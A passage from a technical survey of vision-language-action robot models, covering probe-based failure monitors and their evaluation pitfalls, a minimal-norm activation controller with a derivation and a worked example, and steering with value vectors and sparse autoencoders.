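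Among other successors to SAFE, *SAFECAST* (2026) changes the rollouts used for training and calibration to prepare for new conditions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed rollouts and raises an alarm when the last layer's features are unlike those from the training data or when successive action chunks are inconsistent.

### Following task progress

A monitor can also work without failure data by tracking the robot's progress through the task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues tried this in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), using a π0.5 model fine-tuned for VLABench, a simulator benchmark with ten manipulation tasks and 500 demonstrations of each. They labelled step t of a T-step demonstration with 1 − t/T, the fraction of time remaining, which requires no human judgement. A linear probe on the first layer of the language model predicted this label with an R² of 0.95.

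The alarm compares the probe's estimate of how much of the task remains with the amount expected at that step. If a task usually takes 100 steps, the expected reading at step 60 is 0.4. A reading of 0.7 means the robot is 0.3 behind schedule. The alarm goes off only when this gap exceeds a threshold, so a robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers it.

In the first test, Bhardwaj and colleagues corrupted the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a rollout. A corrupted rollout can still succeed, so this test does not directly measure how well the monitor predicts failure. They scored the monitor by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance). When they held out two of the four types of corruption from SAFE's training, the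 progress monitor scored 0.96 for whole rollouts and the better version of SAFE scored 0.89, although the progress probe was trained without any corrupted images.

A follow-up by the same group, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested actual failures. They ran 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures, and marked the failure times by hand. The AUROC for whole rollouts was 0.91, close to SAFE's 0.93, which needed 300 extra failed rollouts for training and calibration. They also compared the probe with Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per reading and Robometer about 550. With false alarms held to 5%, the monitors had caught these shares of the failures by each point in the episode:

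| Monitor | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Despite an AUROC above 0.9, the progress probe misses more than a third of the failures at this threshold and catches only a fifth of them by the halfway point. The test set also has equal numbers of successes and failures, which makes the monitors' alarms look more reliable than they would be if failures were rarer. With that balance, 93% of the probe's alarms would be correct. If the robot failed in one rollout out of ten, 1,000 rollouts would produce 64 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

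On a real Franka arm, with 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, results varied widely by task. The AUROC for individual moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which means that failing moments usually scored as healthier than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilt beans take up too little of the image to change the hidden state much. Another reason may be that a robot can spill beans without falling behind schedule. The reported average of 0.78 is the highest of all the monitors, but the plain mean of the six task scores is 0.72, which is below the 0.76 of FAIL-Detect, a method that looks for unusual hidden states. The 0.78 might come from pooling the moments from all tasks.

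### An early-warning probe for OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) fitted a logistic probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, and recorded activations inside the feed-forward part of layers 8, 10 and 16. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced task success from 57% to 17%. They counted a step as a positive example if it was within 20 steps of the logged failure, but used 15 steps in the evaluation, a mismatch they acknowledge.

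In failed rollouts with the rectangle, the layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, about chance. The probe's area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged steps that are correct, was only 0.352. If a rollout lasts 500 steps, the 16 steps in the window make up about 3%, so even a small error rate on the other steps can produce more false positives than true positives.

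The monitor also issued so many warnings that an operator would soon start to ignore them. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on rollouts with unobstructed images and required two consecutive scores above it before a warning. On those same rollouts, the monitor still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of 100 episodes even with a clear view.

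Frequent warnings also make lead times look good, so lead time is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. In one trial with the rectangle, the average lead time was 182 steps, far beyond the 20 steps that the probe had learned to recognise. But the monitor issued about ten warnings per episode, and with so many, the first will usually come early whatever the probe detects.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla (2026) trained probes on π0.5's action expert to read movement direction and gripper state, then tested whether the probes' outputs over an episode predicted failure on LIBERO. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor. Summaries of how the model spread its attention over the image also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker predictors. A comparison with control probes trained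 on random direction labels indicated that meaningful labels matter. Because these features summarise an episode, they do not show how early signs of failure appear.

### Failure or elapsed time?

Many simulators stop a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failures run until the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured how this affects failure detection on LIBERO-Spatial. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 runs of the policy and failed ones took 28, so counting the runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. On only the first five runs, which every rollout reached, the detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63. The high scores on full rollouts therefore don't show that the detectors had an early signal, though 14 failures in 500 episodes are too few to rule one out.

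This problem could affect several of the monitors above. SAFE's running total can only rise, so longer rollouts tend to get higher scores. The progress alarm uses elapsed time directly. Even if the probe always gave the same reading, the gap behind schedule would grow with every step, and the longest rollouts would score highest. Bhardwaj and colleagues do show that the probe's reading affects how well the alarm works. The same alarm had an AUROC of 0.93 with π0.5's hidden states, 0.88 with those of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 was built from, and 0.61 with Robometer's. But neither of the two progress studies includes elapsed time alone as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the best reading improves on a constant one.

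The progress probe cannot count steps, because π0.5 receives only the current observation. It has to infer progress from the scene, and may do so just by recognising a stage in a familiar movement. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and left the images unchanged. The first-layer probe gave almost the same readings. It would therefore indicate normal progress while the robot carried the wrong fruit to the plate. The fine-tuned policy made this kind of mistake in all ten episodes of a separate test.

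They then retrained a probe on layer 10 with examples of swapped instructions, labelled as no progress. The retrained probe responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33. It may also have learned only to detect a mismatch between instruction and movement, since the added examples trained it to do that.

Mahato and Ren's probe had an even easier shortcut. The fitting and evaluation rollouts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have recognised particular episodes. When no mistake triggered the failure log, the time limit counted as the failure, so the "about to fail" label partly means "near the end of the rollout". Without refitting, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 on rollouts with a shaking camera. That is still above chance, so the probe probably didn't detect only the black rectangle, but it may have been reading image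 quality or the stage of the task. Mahato and Ren claim only that the steps before failure can be separated from other steps in hindsight.

### Tests on unseen tasks

Testing on new tasks rules out the simplest forms of memorisation. Averaged over four simulated tests, the running-total version of *SAFE* scored 0.81 on tasks from its training set and 0.78 on new ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the progress monitor on three of the six simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The AUROC for whole rollouts was 0.90, about the same as before. On the real arm, the coffee-bean score rose from 0.26 to 0.84 when the task was left out of training, but this change reflects the uncertainty of a score from 20 rollouts more than it reflects generalisation.

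"Unseen" means new to the monitor. The simulated π0.5 had trained on all six tasks, and the monitor still required each task's usual duration. How well the probe reads progress also depends on which tasks it was trained on. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on a single task, the best choice of task gave an R² of 0.39 on the others, while the average across choices was 0.05. With eight training tasks, the best combination reached about 0.85, though some combinations still transferred poorly.

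A threshold is harder to transfer to unseen tasks than a ranking. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on such tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of the certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the baselines. This is a large improvement, but at least one certified run in seven still missed the target, so certification does not guarantee that the target will hold.

### What an alarm can trigger

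An alarm can make the robot stop, back up or ask for help. Stopping is the easiest response, but a robot that stops while holding a full mug still needs someone to take it. Asking for help works only if a person is available and the alarm comes early enough for them to react. Mahato and Ren tried sending a dummy action, repeating the last action and ending the rollout, but they don't consider any of these a way to recover. They suggest passing the score to a separate supervisor, which could hand control to a tested stopping policy.

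Replanning requires some idea of what is going wrong, so Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG to predict one of ten types of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, and used the prediction to choose a correction. They report higher success rates on real robots when a predicted failure triggered steering.

These responses can work even if the signal is a side effect of whatever went wrong rather than a cause of the failure. To show causation, an experimenter would have to change the feature inside the network and find that actions and outcomes change as predicted, and that random changes of the same size do not have that effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues made a first attempt by shifting the progress reading at the first layer by 0.2. The readings at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not move closer to those of a later stage of the task. The experiment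 covered only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

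## Computing the smallest change that moves a feature into its target range

Adding a vector that points along a probe's weights raises the probe's reading, and adding one that points the opposite way lowers it. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller uses this to keep the reading within a target range. At each forward pass, the controller adds nothing if the reading is already in the range, and otherwise adds the shortest vector that brings the reading to the edge of the range.

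### Deriving the formula

Let x be the pooled representation at some layer, and let the probe's reading be r = W·x + b. The user wants the reading to lie between ξmin and ξmax. The controller therefore has to find the vector u that minimises ‖u‖² subject to

ξmin ≤ W·(x + u) + b ≤ ξmax.

Because the probe is linear, adding u changes the reading by W·u, whatever x is. Any u is the sum of a part along W and a part v at right angles to it, so u = cW + v with W·v = 0. The reading then changes by c‖W‖², while the squared length of u is c²‖W‖² + ‖v‖². The part v makes the vector longer without affecting the reading, so the shortest solution has v = 0. It also moves the reading no further than the nearest end of the range. That leaves three cases:

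- If r > ξmax, then u = (ξmax − r) W/‖W‖².
- If r < ξmin, then u = (ξmin − r) W/‖W‖².
- Otherwise, u = 0.

If a constraint has only an upper limit, such as "lift the bowl no higher than 10 cm", ξmin is minus infinity and the second case never occurs.

All the vectors x with the same reading form a flat surface perpendicular to W. The vectors with allowed readings fill a slab of thickness (ξmax − ξmin)/‖W‖ between two such surfaces. The shortest way into the slab from a point outside is straight towards the nearer face, along W or −W, so the controller projects x onto the slab.

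Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) derived this formula for language models in *LiSeCo*. They used it to make text less toxic or less negative and to switch it from English to Spanish. (Amo Alonso also co-wrote the robot paper.) They distinguish steering, which pushes a representation in a helpful direction, from control, which guarantees that the representation ends up in a stated region. Their proof uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a general test for the best solution under constraints, and gives the same three cases.

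The paper's version also covers probes that pass the weighted sum through an increasing function, such as the logistic function for yes-or-no features. With the logistic function, the user's limits are probabilities and must be converted to weighted sums with ln(p/(1 − p)) before using the formula. For example, if the probability that a mug grasp is by the handle should be at least 0.9, W·x + b must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

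### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and a probe for lift height in metres has W = (0.3, 0.4) and b = 0.05. For x = (0.5, 0.25), the predicted lift is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 m. The ceiling is 0.10 m, so the reading has to fall by 0.20. Since ‖W‖² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the controller adds

u = (−0.20/0.25) × (0.3, 0.4) = (−0.24, −0.32).

The new representation is (0.26, −0.07), and its reading is 0.078 − 0.028 + 0.05 = 0.10 m. The vector u has length 0.40. Changing only the first coordinate would also work, but it would have to change by −0.67.

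Many steering methods add the same vector every time. The table compares a fixed shift of (−0.24, −0.32) with the adaptive rule for three samples:

| Predicted lift | After the fixed shift | Vector added by the adaptive rule | After the adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m | −0.08 m | (−0.024, −0.032) | 0.10 m |
| 0.30 m | 0.10 m | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.10 m |
| 0.36 m | 0.16 m | (−0.312, −0.416) | 0.10 m |

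The fixed shift lowers every reading by 0.20 m. This leaves the highest sample above the ceiling and pushes the lowest to a lift of −8 cm, which would put the bowl inside the table. A larger fixed shift could bring all three samples below the ceiling, but it would push the lowest to −14 cm. Buurmeijer and colleagues show the same pattern at layer 9 of π0.5. Fixed interventions moved all the readings without narrowing their spread, so some samples stayed outside the target range, while the controller put the readings inside it.

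Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider a different problem, minimising an unwanted attribute with an added vector of limited length. The best solution is to add a vector of the maximum length, pointing against W, for every input. This fixed-length push limits how much the intervention can disturb the model, but it doesn't fix where the reading ends up.

The adaptive rule leaves no margin for error because it puts every corrected sample exactly on the edge of the target range. If the robot followed the corrected readings but with a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about half of the corrected lifts would exceed the 10 cm ceiling. If the errors were normally distributed, lowering the controller's ceiling to 6.7 cm would reduce that share to 5%.

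Results from language models also suggest that aiming well inside the range helps. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) applied LiSeCo to eight models and varied the maximum probability the probe could assign to the unwanted language. The strictest limit they tried, 10⁻⁸, worked best for most of the models. Meeting it requires a weighted sum about 18 units beyond the point where the probe gives both languages equal probability.

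### Why every token receives the same vector

The formula gives a change u to the average of the token vectors, but the next layer takes the full matrix of N tokens. Many changes to that matrix would shift the average by u. Buurmeijer and colleagues add u to every token, and they prove that this is the smallest change with the required effect.

Let δⱼ be the change to token j. For the average to move by u, the changes must add up to Nu. Write each one as δⱼ = u + eⱼ, where eⱼ is its deviation from u. The deviations then add up to zero, and the total squared size of the change is

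Σ‖δⱼ‖² = N‖u‖² + 2u·Σeⱼ + Σ‖eⱼ‖² = N‖u‖² + Σ‖eⱼ‖².

The total squared size of the change is smallest when every eⱼ is zero, so that every token receives exactly u. It then equals N‖u‖², so the shortest u also gives the smallest change to the full matrix. Putting the whole change on one token would mean adding Nu to it. With 280 tokens, this would make the total squared size 280 times as large.

This question does not arise in LiSeCo, which reads and changes only the last token. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat that token as a summary of the sequence because, in the language models they used, only the last token can draw on the whole preceding text. Buurmeijer and colleagues use an average as their summary, so they spread the change evenly across all tokens, including those that have little to do with the feature. If the feature depended mainly on a few tokens, a probe on those tokens would lead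 to a different intervention, which might disturb the rest of the scene less.

### What "smallest" leaves out

The derivation measures the size of a change by its ordinary length, which penalizes changes equally in all directions of the hidden state. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that this is wrong for language models because features are crowded in some directions and sparse in others, so a short push towards a crowded region can alter many features at once. They estimate this damage as uᵀΣu, where Σ is a matrix computed from the model's typical activations. On one 14-billion-parameter model, this measure correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 across six benchmarks.

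Their method rotates the activation to a chosen angle and keeps its length fixed, but the same penalty could be used in the slab problem. If the reading has to change by g, the vector with the smallest penalty is u = gΣ⁻¹W/(W·Σ⁻¹W), which equals the earlier formula when Σ is the identity matrix. If changes to the first coordinate in the worked example were penalized four times as heavily as changes to the second, the best vector would be about (−0.08, −0.44). This is slightly longer than (−0.24, −0.32), but its penalty is a third lower. Buurmeijer and colleagues use ordinary length, and it is not known whether a weighted penalty would better preserve a robot's skills.

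Even the shortest vector can change features the user wanted to leave alone. Suppose a second probe, for the gripper's sideways position, has weights of (0.5, 0). The push of (−0.24, −0.32) would lower its reading by 0.12 m. The controller could keep that reading constant by adding (0, −0.5) instead, though this vector is longer. With many features and a range for each, finding the smallest change becomes a quadratic programme. Standard software can solve it, but there is no three-case formula. Buurmeijer and colleagues give the closed form only for a single feature.

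### The modified forward pass

Before the robot runs, the user chooses the layers at which to read the feature and the layers at which to change it. The second set must be part of the first, because the controller needs a reading. A forward pass then goes as follows:

1. The model runs as usual up to a layer with a probe, where the program computes the reading.
2. If the layer also has a controller, the program calculates u from the three cases and adds it to every token.
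3. The next layer takes in the changed hidden state, and the model goes on to produce its action.

In a hybrid model such as π0.5, the change reaches the action expert because it attends to the changed tokens.

If several layers have controllers, each one corrects the reading at its own layer independently. Cheng and Amo Alonso started from the problem of minimising the combined size of the changes at all layers. Solving it would require predicting how a change at one layer affects the readings at later ones. That calculation is slow and may not find the best solution because the layers are strongly nonlinear. Treating each layer separately still puts every reading in its range, but the combined change may be larger than necessary.

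In tests, intervening at several layers worked better than intervening at one. When Llama 3 was steered from English to Spanish, a language classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.78 of being Spanish with an intervention at the middle layer only, and 0.99 with interventions from layer 8 onwards. Intervening at the earlier layers as well brought no further gain and made the text less natural.

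Buurmeijer and colleagues measured inference time over 50 forward passes and found that the robot controller increased it by about 1%. The controller's arithmetic accounts for very little of this increase. Averaging the tokens and adding u takes about 4,000 additions per token in a model with 2,048 dimensions, while one layer of a model like π0 needs on the order of 100 million multiplications per token. Most of the increase is probably the fixed time needed to start a few more operations on the graphics card.

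Instead of changing the hidden state, one can generate several action chunks and execute one that satisfies the constraint. In the same measurements, this increased median inference time by 16% with 5 candidates and by 583% with 100.

### How strongly the actions respond

Changing a probe's reading is only useful if the model's actions change with it. To test whether they do, Buurmeijer and colleagues added αW to the hidden state, where W is the weight vector of a probe for one action feature and α sets the strength. They did this at one layer at a time in the LIBERO versions of π0 and π0-FAST, trying a range of layers and strengths. For each combination, they measured the average change in the commanded action over 50 LIBERO episodes.

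For all six continuous action features, such as commanded vertical movement, increasing the push strength α produced gradual changes in the average output that generally followed the order of α. This happened in both models, even though they generate actions differently. The gripper command also tended to follow the order of α, but less regularly. This may be because the command is usually close to fully open or fully closed, so a push has little effect until it is strong enough to flip it.

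The results show that these interventions change the action output, but they are weaker evidence that the effect is specific to the probe's direction. A smooth function responds almost proportionally to any small enough change in its input, so adding a random vector might also produce a graded response. The sweep doesn't compare the probe's direction with random vectors of the same length. The results are also averages, so the response in an individual scene could be much less orderly.

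The same push had less effect in later layers. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the hidden states grow. Each layer in such a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so the hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer. But each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the layer's computation therefore depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a hidden state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

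*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growing hidden states also make it harder for a model's own later layers to change the representation much. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the layers' contributions in Llama 3.1 70B drop sharply relative to the hidden state around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

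The sweep probably exaggerates the decline because it holds α fixed. If all hidden states become ten times as long, a probe needs weights only a tenth as large to give the same readings. The vector αW is then a tenth as long, so the push is a hundred times weaker relative to the hidden state. The controller's formula avoids this problem by dividing by ‖W‖², which makes u longer when the weights are smaller, so u grows in proportion to the hidden state. The scaling is exact only if the hidden states grow evenly in all directions and the fitting procedure does not itself limit the weights. Other methods adjust for growth explicitly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), for instance, scales its targets by the typical activation length at each layer.

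Late pushes also have fewer layers left in which to take effect. In π0, a push after layer 16 of 18 can influence the action expert only through the last two layers. So growing hidden states are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the sweep cannot separate the two effects.

### What the controller guarantees

After the addition, the probe's reading at that layer is guaranteed to fall inside the target range, apart from rounding errors. This holds for every input, including images unlike any in the training data.

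The controller always moves the probe's reading into the target range. This follows from algebra alone, so it would be true even of a useless probe, such as one fitted to shuffled labels or one with a randomly chosen W. The result at layer 9 of π0.5 therefore confirms that the controller works as designed, but it doesn't show how the robot behaves. Buurmeijer and colleagues make the same distinction and test the robot's behaviour separately, in simulation and on a real arm.

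Correcting the reading may not produce the intended movement. Later layers can cancel the change or fail to use it, as happened when Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's progress reading at the first layer. The action expert may depend on other information. Even if the commanded action changes as intended, friction or contact can make the arm move differently.

Cheng and Amo Alonso state that controlling the hidden state would guarantee the final output if, for every possible hidden state, the probe gave exactly the value that the rest of the model goes on to produce. A high score on recorded data does not establish this, because the controller creates hidden states that the model might never have produced by itself. For a robot, the probe would also have to account for the motors and the physics of the scene. They call these assumptions strong even for text and say they rarely hold in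 practice.

Their experiments show how large the gap can be. Stricter limits on toxicity and negativity steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative text, but even the strictest did not eliminate it. With Gemma 2, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.91 on prompts like those used to fit the probe, and 0.29 on computer code. The model often switched to French or Portuguese instead, which the probe was not trained to rule out because it was trained only to tell English from Spanish.

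Comparisons with fixed vectors are also mixed. Michaelov and colleagues found that LiSeCo did better than a fixed vector, the average difference between two languages, on five of their eight models, worse on two, and not clearly different on one. They applied LiSeCo at nearly all layers and the fixed vector at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting the intervention to each input. They suggest that LiSeCo fails where the probe separates two languages accurately but along a boundary that the model doesn't use when generating text.

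The guarantee helps diagnose why an intervention fails. If a fixed vector has no effect, it may have been too small. But if the controller has put the reading well inside the target range and the behaviour still doesn't change, the likelier explanation is that the model doesn't use the feature the way the probe reads it. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan (2026) reports such a mismatch in the action expert of a VLA, where behavioural features were "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable".

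The controller also receives no direct information about whether it has succeeded. If the probe predicts a lift of 9 cm while the arm is at 25 cm, the controller adds nothing. New camera images can correct this only if they change the probe's reading. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the intervention's strength at each time step from the measured difference between the desired and actual values.

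## Finding steering directions without labelled examples

Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller needs a probe fitted to labelled values of the feature. Producing those labels can take a lot of work, and researchers can only label features they have already thought of. Other methods derive steering directions from the model's weights, from recordings of its hidden states, or from the difference between successful and failed rollouts. A person still has to choose among the directions and check how they affect the robot.

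### Neurons that correspond to words

After attention, each transformer layer passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. For an input x, neuron i computes a number fᵢ(x) and adds fᵢ(x)wᵢ to the hidden state. The vector wᵢ, called the neuron's value vector, stays fixed after training. The network's output is therefore a weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ fᵢ(x)wᵢ.

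Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used value vectors to steer OpenVLA and π0-FAST. A value vector has the same number of dimensions as the hidden states that the model converts into tokens at its last layer, so multiplying it by the conversion matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "fast", "faster" and "quick" score highest, the vector's neuron may be related to speed.

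This might not have worked in a model that outputs only action tokens, so Häon and colleagues tested ten random value vectors from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built on. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its 30 highest-scoring tokens followed a common pattern. The two models had similar shares of meaningful vectors. In π0, the high-scoring tokens included "tough", "strength" and "strongest" for one vector in layer 15, and given names such as Javier and Jorge for another in layer 18. Robot training had therefore preserved much of the vocabulary, though π0 does not necessarily use it.

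Steering with value vectors takes four steps:

1. Compute the token scores of every value vector.
2. Choose a set S of neurons whose top tokens relate to the target word.
3. In each forward pass, set the activation of every neuron in S to a constant α and leave the other neurons alone.
4. Let the later layers process the result.

Step 3 changes the layer's output by the sum of (α − fᵢ(x))wᵢ over the neurons in S. If a neuron's activation would have been 3 and α is 10, the intervention adds 7wᵢ. α stays the same throughout the rollout, regardless of how the robot moves.

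OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, too many to read by hand. To automate the search, Häon and colleagues represented each vector as a weighted average of the embeddings of its top five tokens, grouped similar vectors, and picked the group closest to the target word's embedding. But words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, and some vectors promote both. Of the six "low" vectors they later chose for a real robot, two also had "high" among their top ten tokens.

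### Fast, slow and up in simulation

Häon and colleagues first tested the method on OpenVLA with LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten multi-stage tasks. They picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons by hand, tried constants from 2 to 20, and ran ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved an average of 27.73% farther with fast clusters than with slow ones, and up to 148.54% farther in some settings.

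These percentages compare two interventions, so they do not show how either cluster changed the robot's normal speed. Häon and colleagues report displacement here, not task success. The effect also varied more than the average suggests. Across ten comparisons, effect sizes (the difference divided by its standard deviation) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so the direction reversed slightly in at least one. All ten were significant at p < 0.001, but an effect as small as 0.091 would not normally reach that level with 100 pairs of rollouts. The tests probably counted individual time steps as separate samples, which would overstate the evidence.

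A second experiment compared "up" clusters from different depths. The average displacement was 0.007 for clusters from the first half of the value vectors, 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for the whole model. Häon and colleagues infer that ideas about motion are concentrated in late layers. But they searched each half separately, so the clusters differed in their neurons as well as their depth. In the one whole-model cluster they list, nine of the ten neurons come from the second half, which may be why the second-half and whole-model results are so close. They also measured displacement along the y axis. The simulator normally uses z for height, so unless they renamed the axes, these numbers may not measure upward movement.

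The depth result seems to contradict Buurmeijer and colleagues' finding that the same push has less effect in later layers, possibly because the two groups found their directions differently. A probe at an early layer is fitted to that layer's representation, while the word scores of an early value vector come from a matrix that the model only uses at its last layer. A word such as "up" may therefore describe an early neuron less accurately than a late one.

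### Trials on a UR5 arm

The hardware trials used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial arm that was not in the model's training data. Häon and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on two small datasets they recorded themselves. One had 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, 25 each at low, medium and high lifts. The other had 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions did not include height or speed, so the model was trained on these variations without labels for them.

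Each behaviour had a cluster of six value vectors, selected by keyword, with α set to 10. The keywords for the slow cluster were "slow" and "safe", and half of its vectors favoured words about safety. The baselines were no intervention, six random value vectors with the same α, and a changed prompt such as "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten rollouts.

The "low" cluster produced the lowest lifts, while the "high" cluster left them close to the baseline. Random vectors had little effect, which supports the idea that the choice of vectors matters, although there was only one random set. Changing the prompt had less effect than steering, but this was a weak baseline because fine-tuning had never linked those words to the robot's movement. Fine-tuning with the height written in each instruction would have been a stronger comparison, but it needs labels.

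In the speed trial, Häon and colleagues ran all versions of the model on the same observations but executed only the unsteered model's actions. Steering with the "slow" cluster produced the shortest predicted movements, and steering with the "fast" cluster again gave results close to the baseline. Steering therefore changed the predicted actions on scenes from normal rollouts, but the trial did not test whether a steered arm would move more slowly over a whole task, since its own actions would have led to different scenes.

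In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried value vectors on a harder problem. Their Mobile ALOHA arm faced a group of red chip bags and a group of yellow ones, and the instruction was "Approach the chips". They steered a fine-tuned π0.5 with six vectors for each colour, again with a constant of 10 and ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those of random vectors, and steering did not reliably move the arm towards the matching colour. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better. Changing how far an arm moves may be easier than changing its destination, but the two studies also used different models and fine-tuning data.

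### Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Value vectors are useful only if the model has given a concept its own neuron. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and then one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a few active features:

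z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h. Each entry zᵢ measures how active feature i is, and the matching column dᵢ of W_d is a possible steering direction. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues learned 32,768 directions for a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, with 64 active at a time on average. In simulation, their SAEs for π0.5 had only as many directions as hidden-state dimensions. For the real robot, their SAEs for the action expert had 8,192 directions for 1,024 dimensions.

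Training an SAE requires no feature labels, but it requires recordings of the model performing tasks. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 rollouts of every task. Häon and colleagues chose value vectors partly to avoid collecting such recordings.

To steer with feature i, one multiplies its activity by α and adds the resulting change to the hidden state:

h′ = h + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ.

An α of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles its contribution. Adding only the change to h preserves the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. But if the feature is inactive, zᵢ is zero and no value of α has any effect. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) points out that scaling can only adjust what the model already represents. Switching on an inactive feature requires adding a multiple of dᵢ to h.

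### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot working

Before trusting an SAE's features, researchers can replace the policy's hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it and run the robot. If the robot's success rate collapses, the reconstruction is missing information the policy needs. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is low.

The clearest example comes from π0.5, whose action expert has 50 action tokens, one for each step of the coming movement. Grant and colleagues trained one type of SAE on single tokens and another on the average of all 50. With the averaged version, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although that SAE explained more than 95% of the variance.

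This is probably because the error measures how well the SAE reproduces the average. Each token hⱼ equals m + eⱼ, where m is the average and eⱼ is the token's difference from it. An SAE trained on m can have zero error even though every eⱼ is lost. These differences distinguish reaching for the object, grasping it and finishing the task. Without them, the policy gets the same content for all 50 steps.

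The 89.9% equals the unmodified policy's average success rate over the four LIBERO suites, so the drop combines the effect of averaging with the effect of using an SAE at all. In a direct comparison, success was 81% with single tokens and 3% with averages, so averaging still causes nearly all of the drop.

Averaging affected other models differently. It reduced success from 80% to 7% in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. It made almost no difference in SmolVLA, a small open model (67% and 66%), and raised success from 51% to 80% in X-VLA. The drop in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when Grant and colleagues added the reconstruction to the existing tokens as a correction instead of replacing them, which suggests that overwriting the differences between tokens caused the drop.

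The original OpenVLA performs much worse when it runs on SAE reconstructions, even if the SAE was trained on single tokens. At layer 16, Jin and colleagues' SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot completed none of its tasks when running on the reconstruction. At layer 31, the last layer, it succeeded in 34.8% of rollouts, compared with 68.0% without the reconstruction. Both groups attribute the failures to the action tokens. A small error can move an action into a different bin, and each wrong token affects the ones after it. In Jin and colleagues' failed rollouts, the arm typically stopped moving, so the model kept receiving the same image and the arm stayed stuck. In π0.5, success stayed at 95% or more with the same group's reconstructions at every layer they tested.

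Only 3.1% of the layer-16 SAE's features ever became active, so the 99.9% may mostly reflect a few very large components of the hidden state. The details that determine the action could then be in the remaining 0.1%.

### General and memorised features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features but doesn't identify what each one represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports some features that represent general skills, corresponding to motion primitives (basic movements that recur across tasks) or to meanings, and others that are memorised from particular training episodes. Steering with a general feature might work in a new scene, while steering with a memorised one may only reproduce part of a training demonstration.

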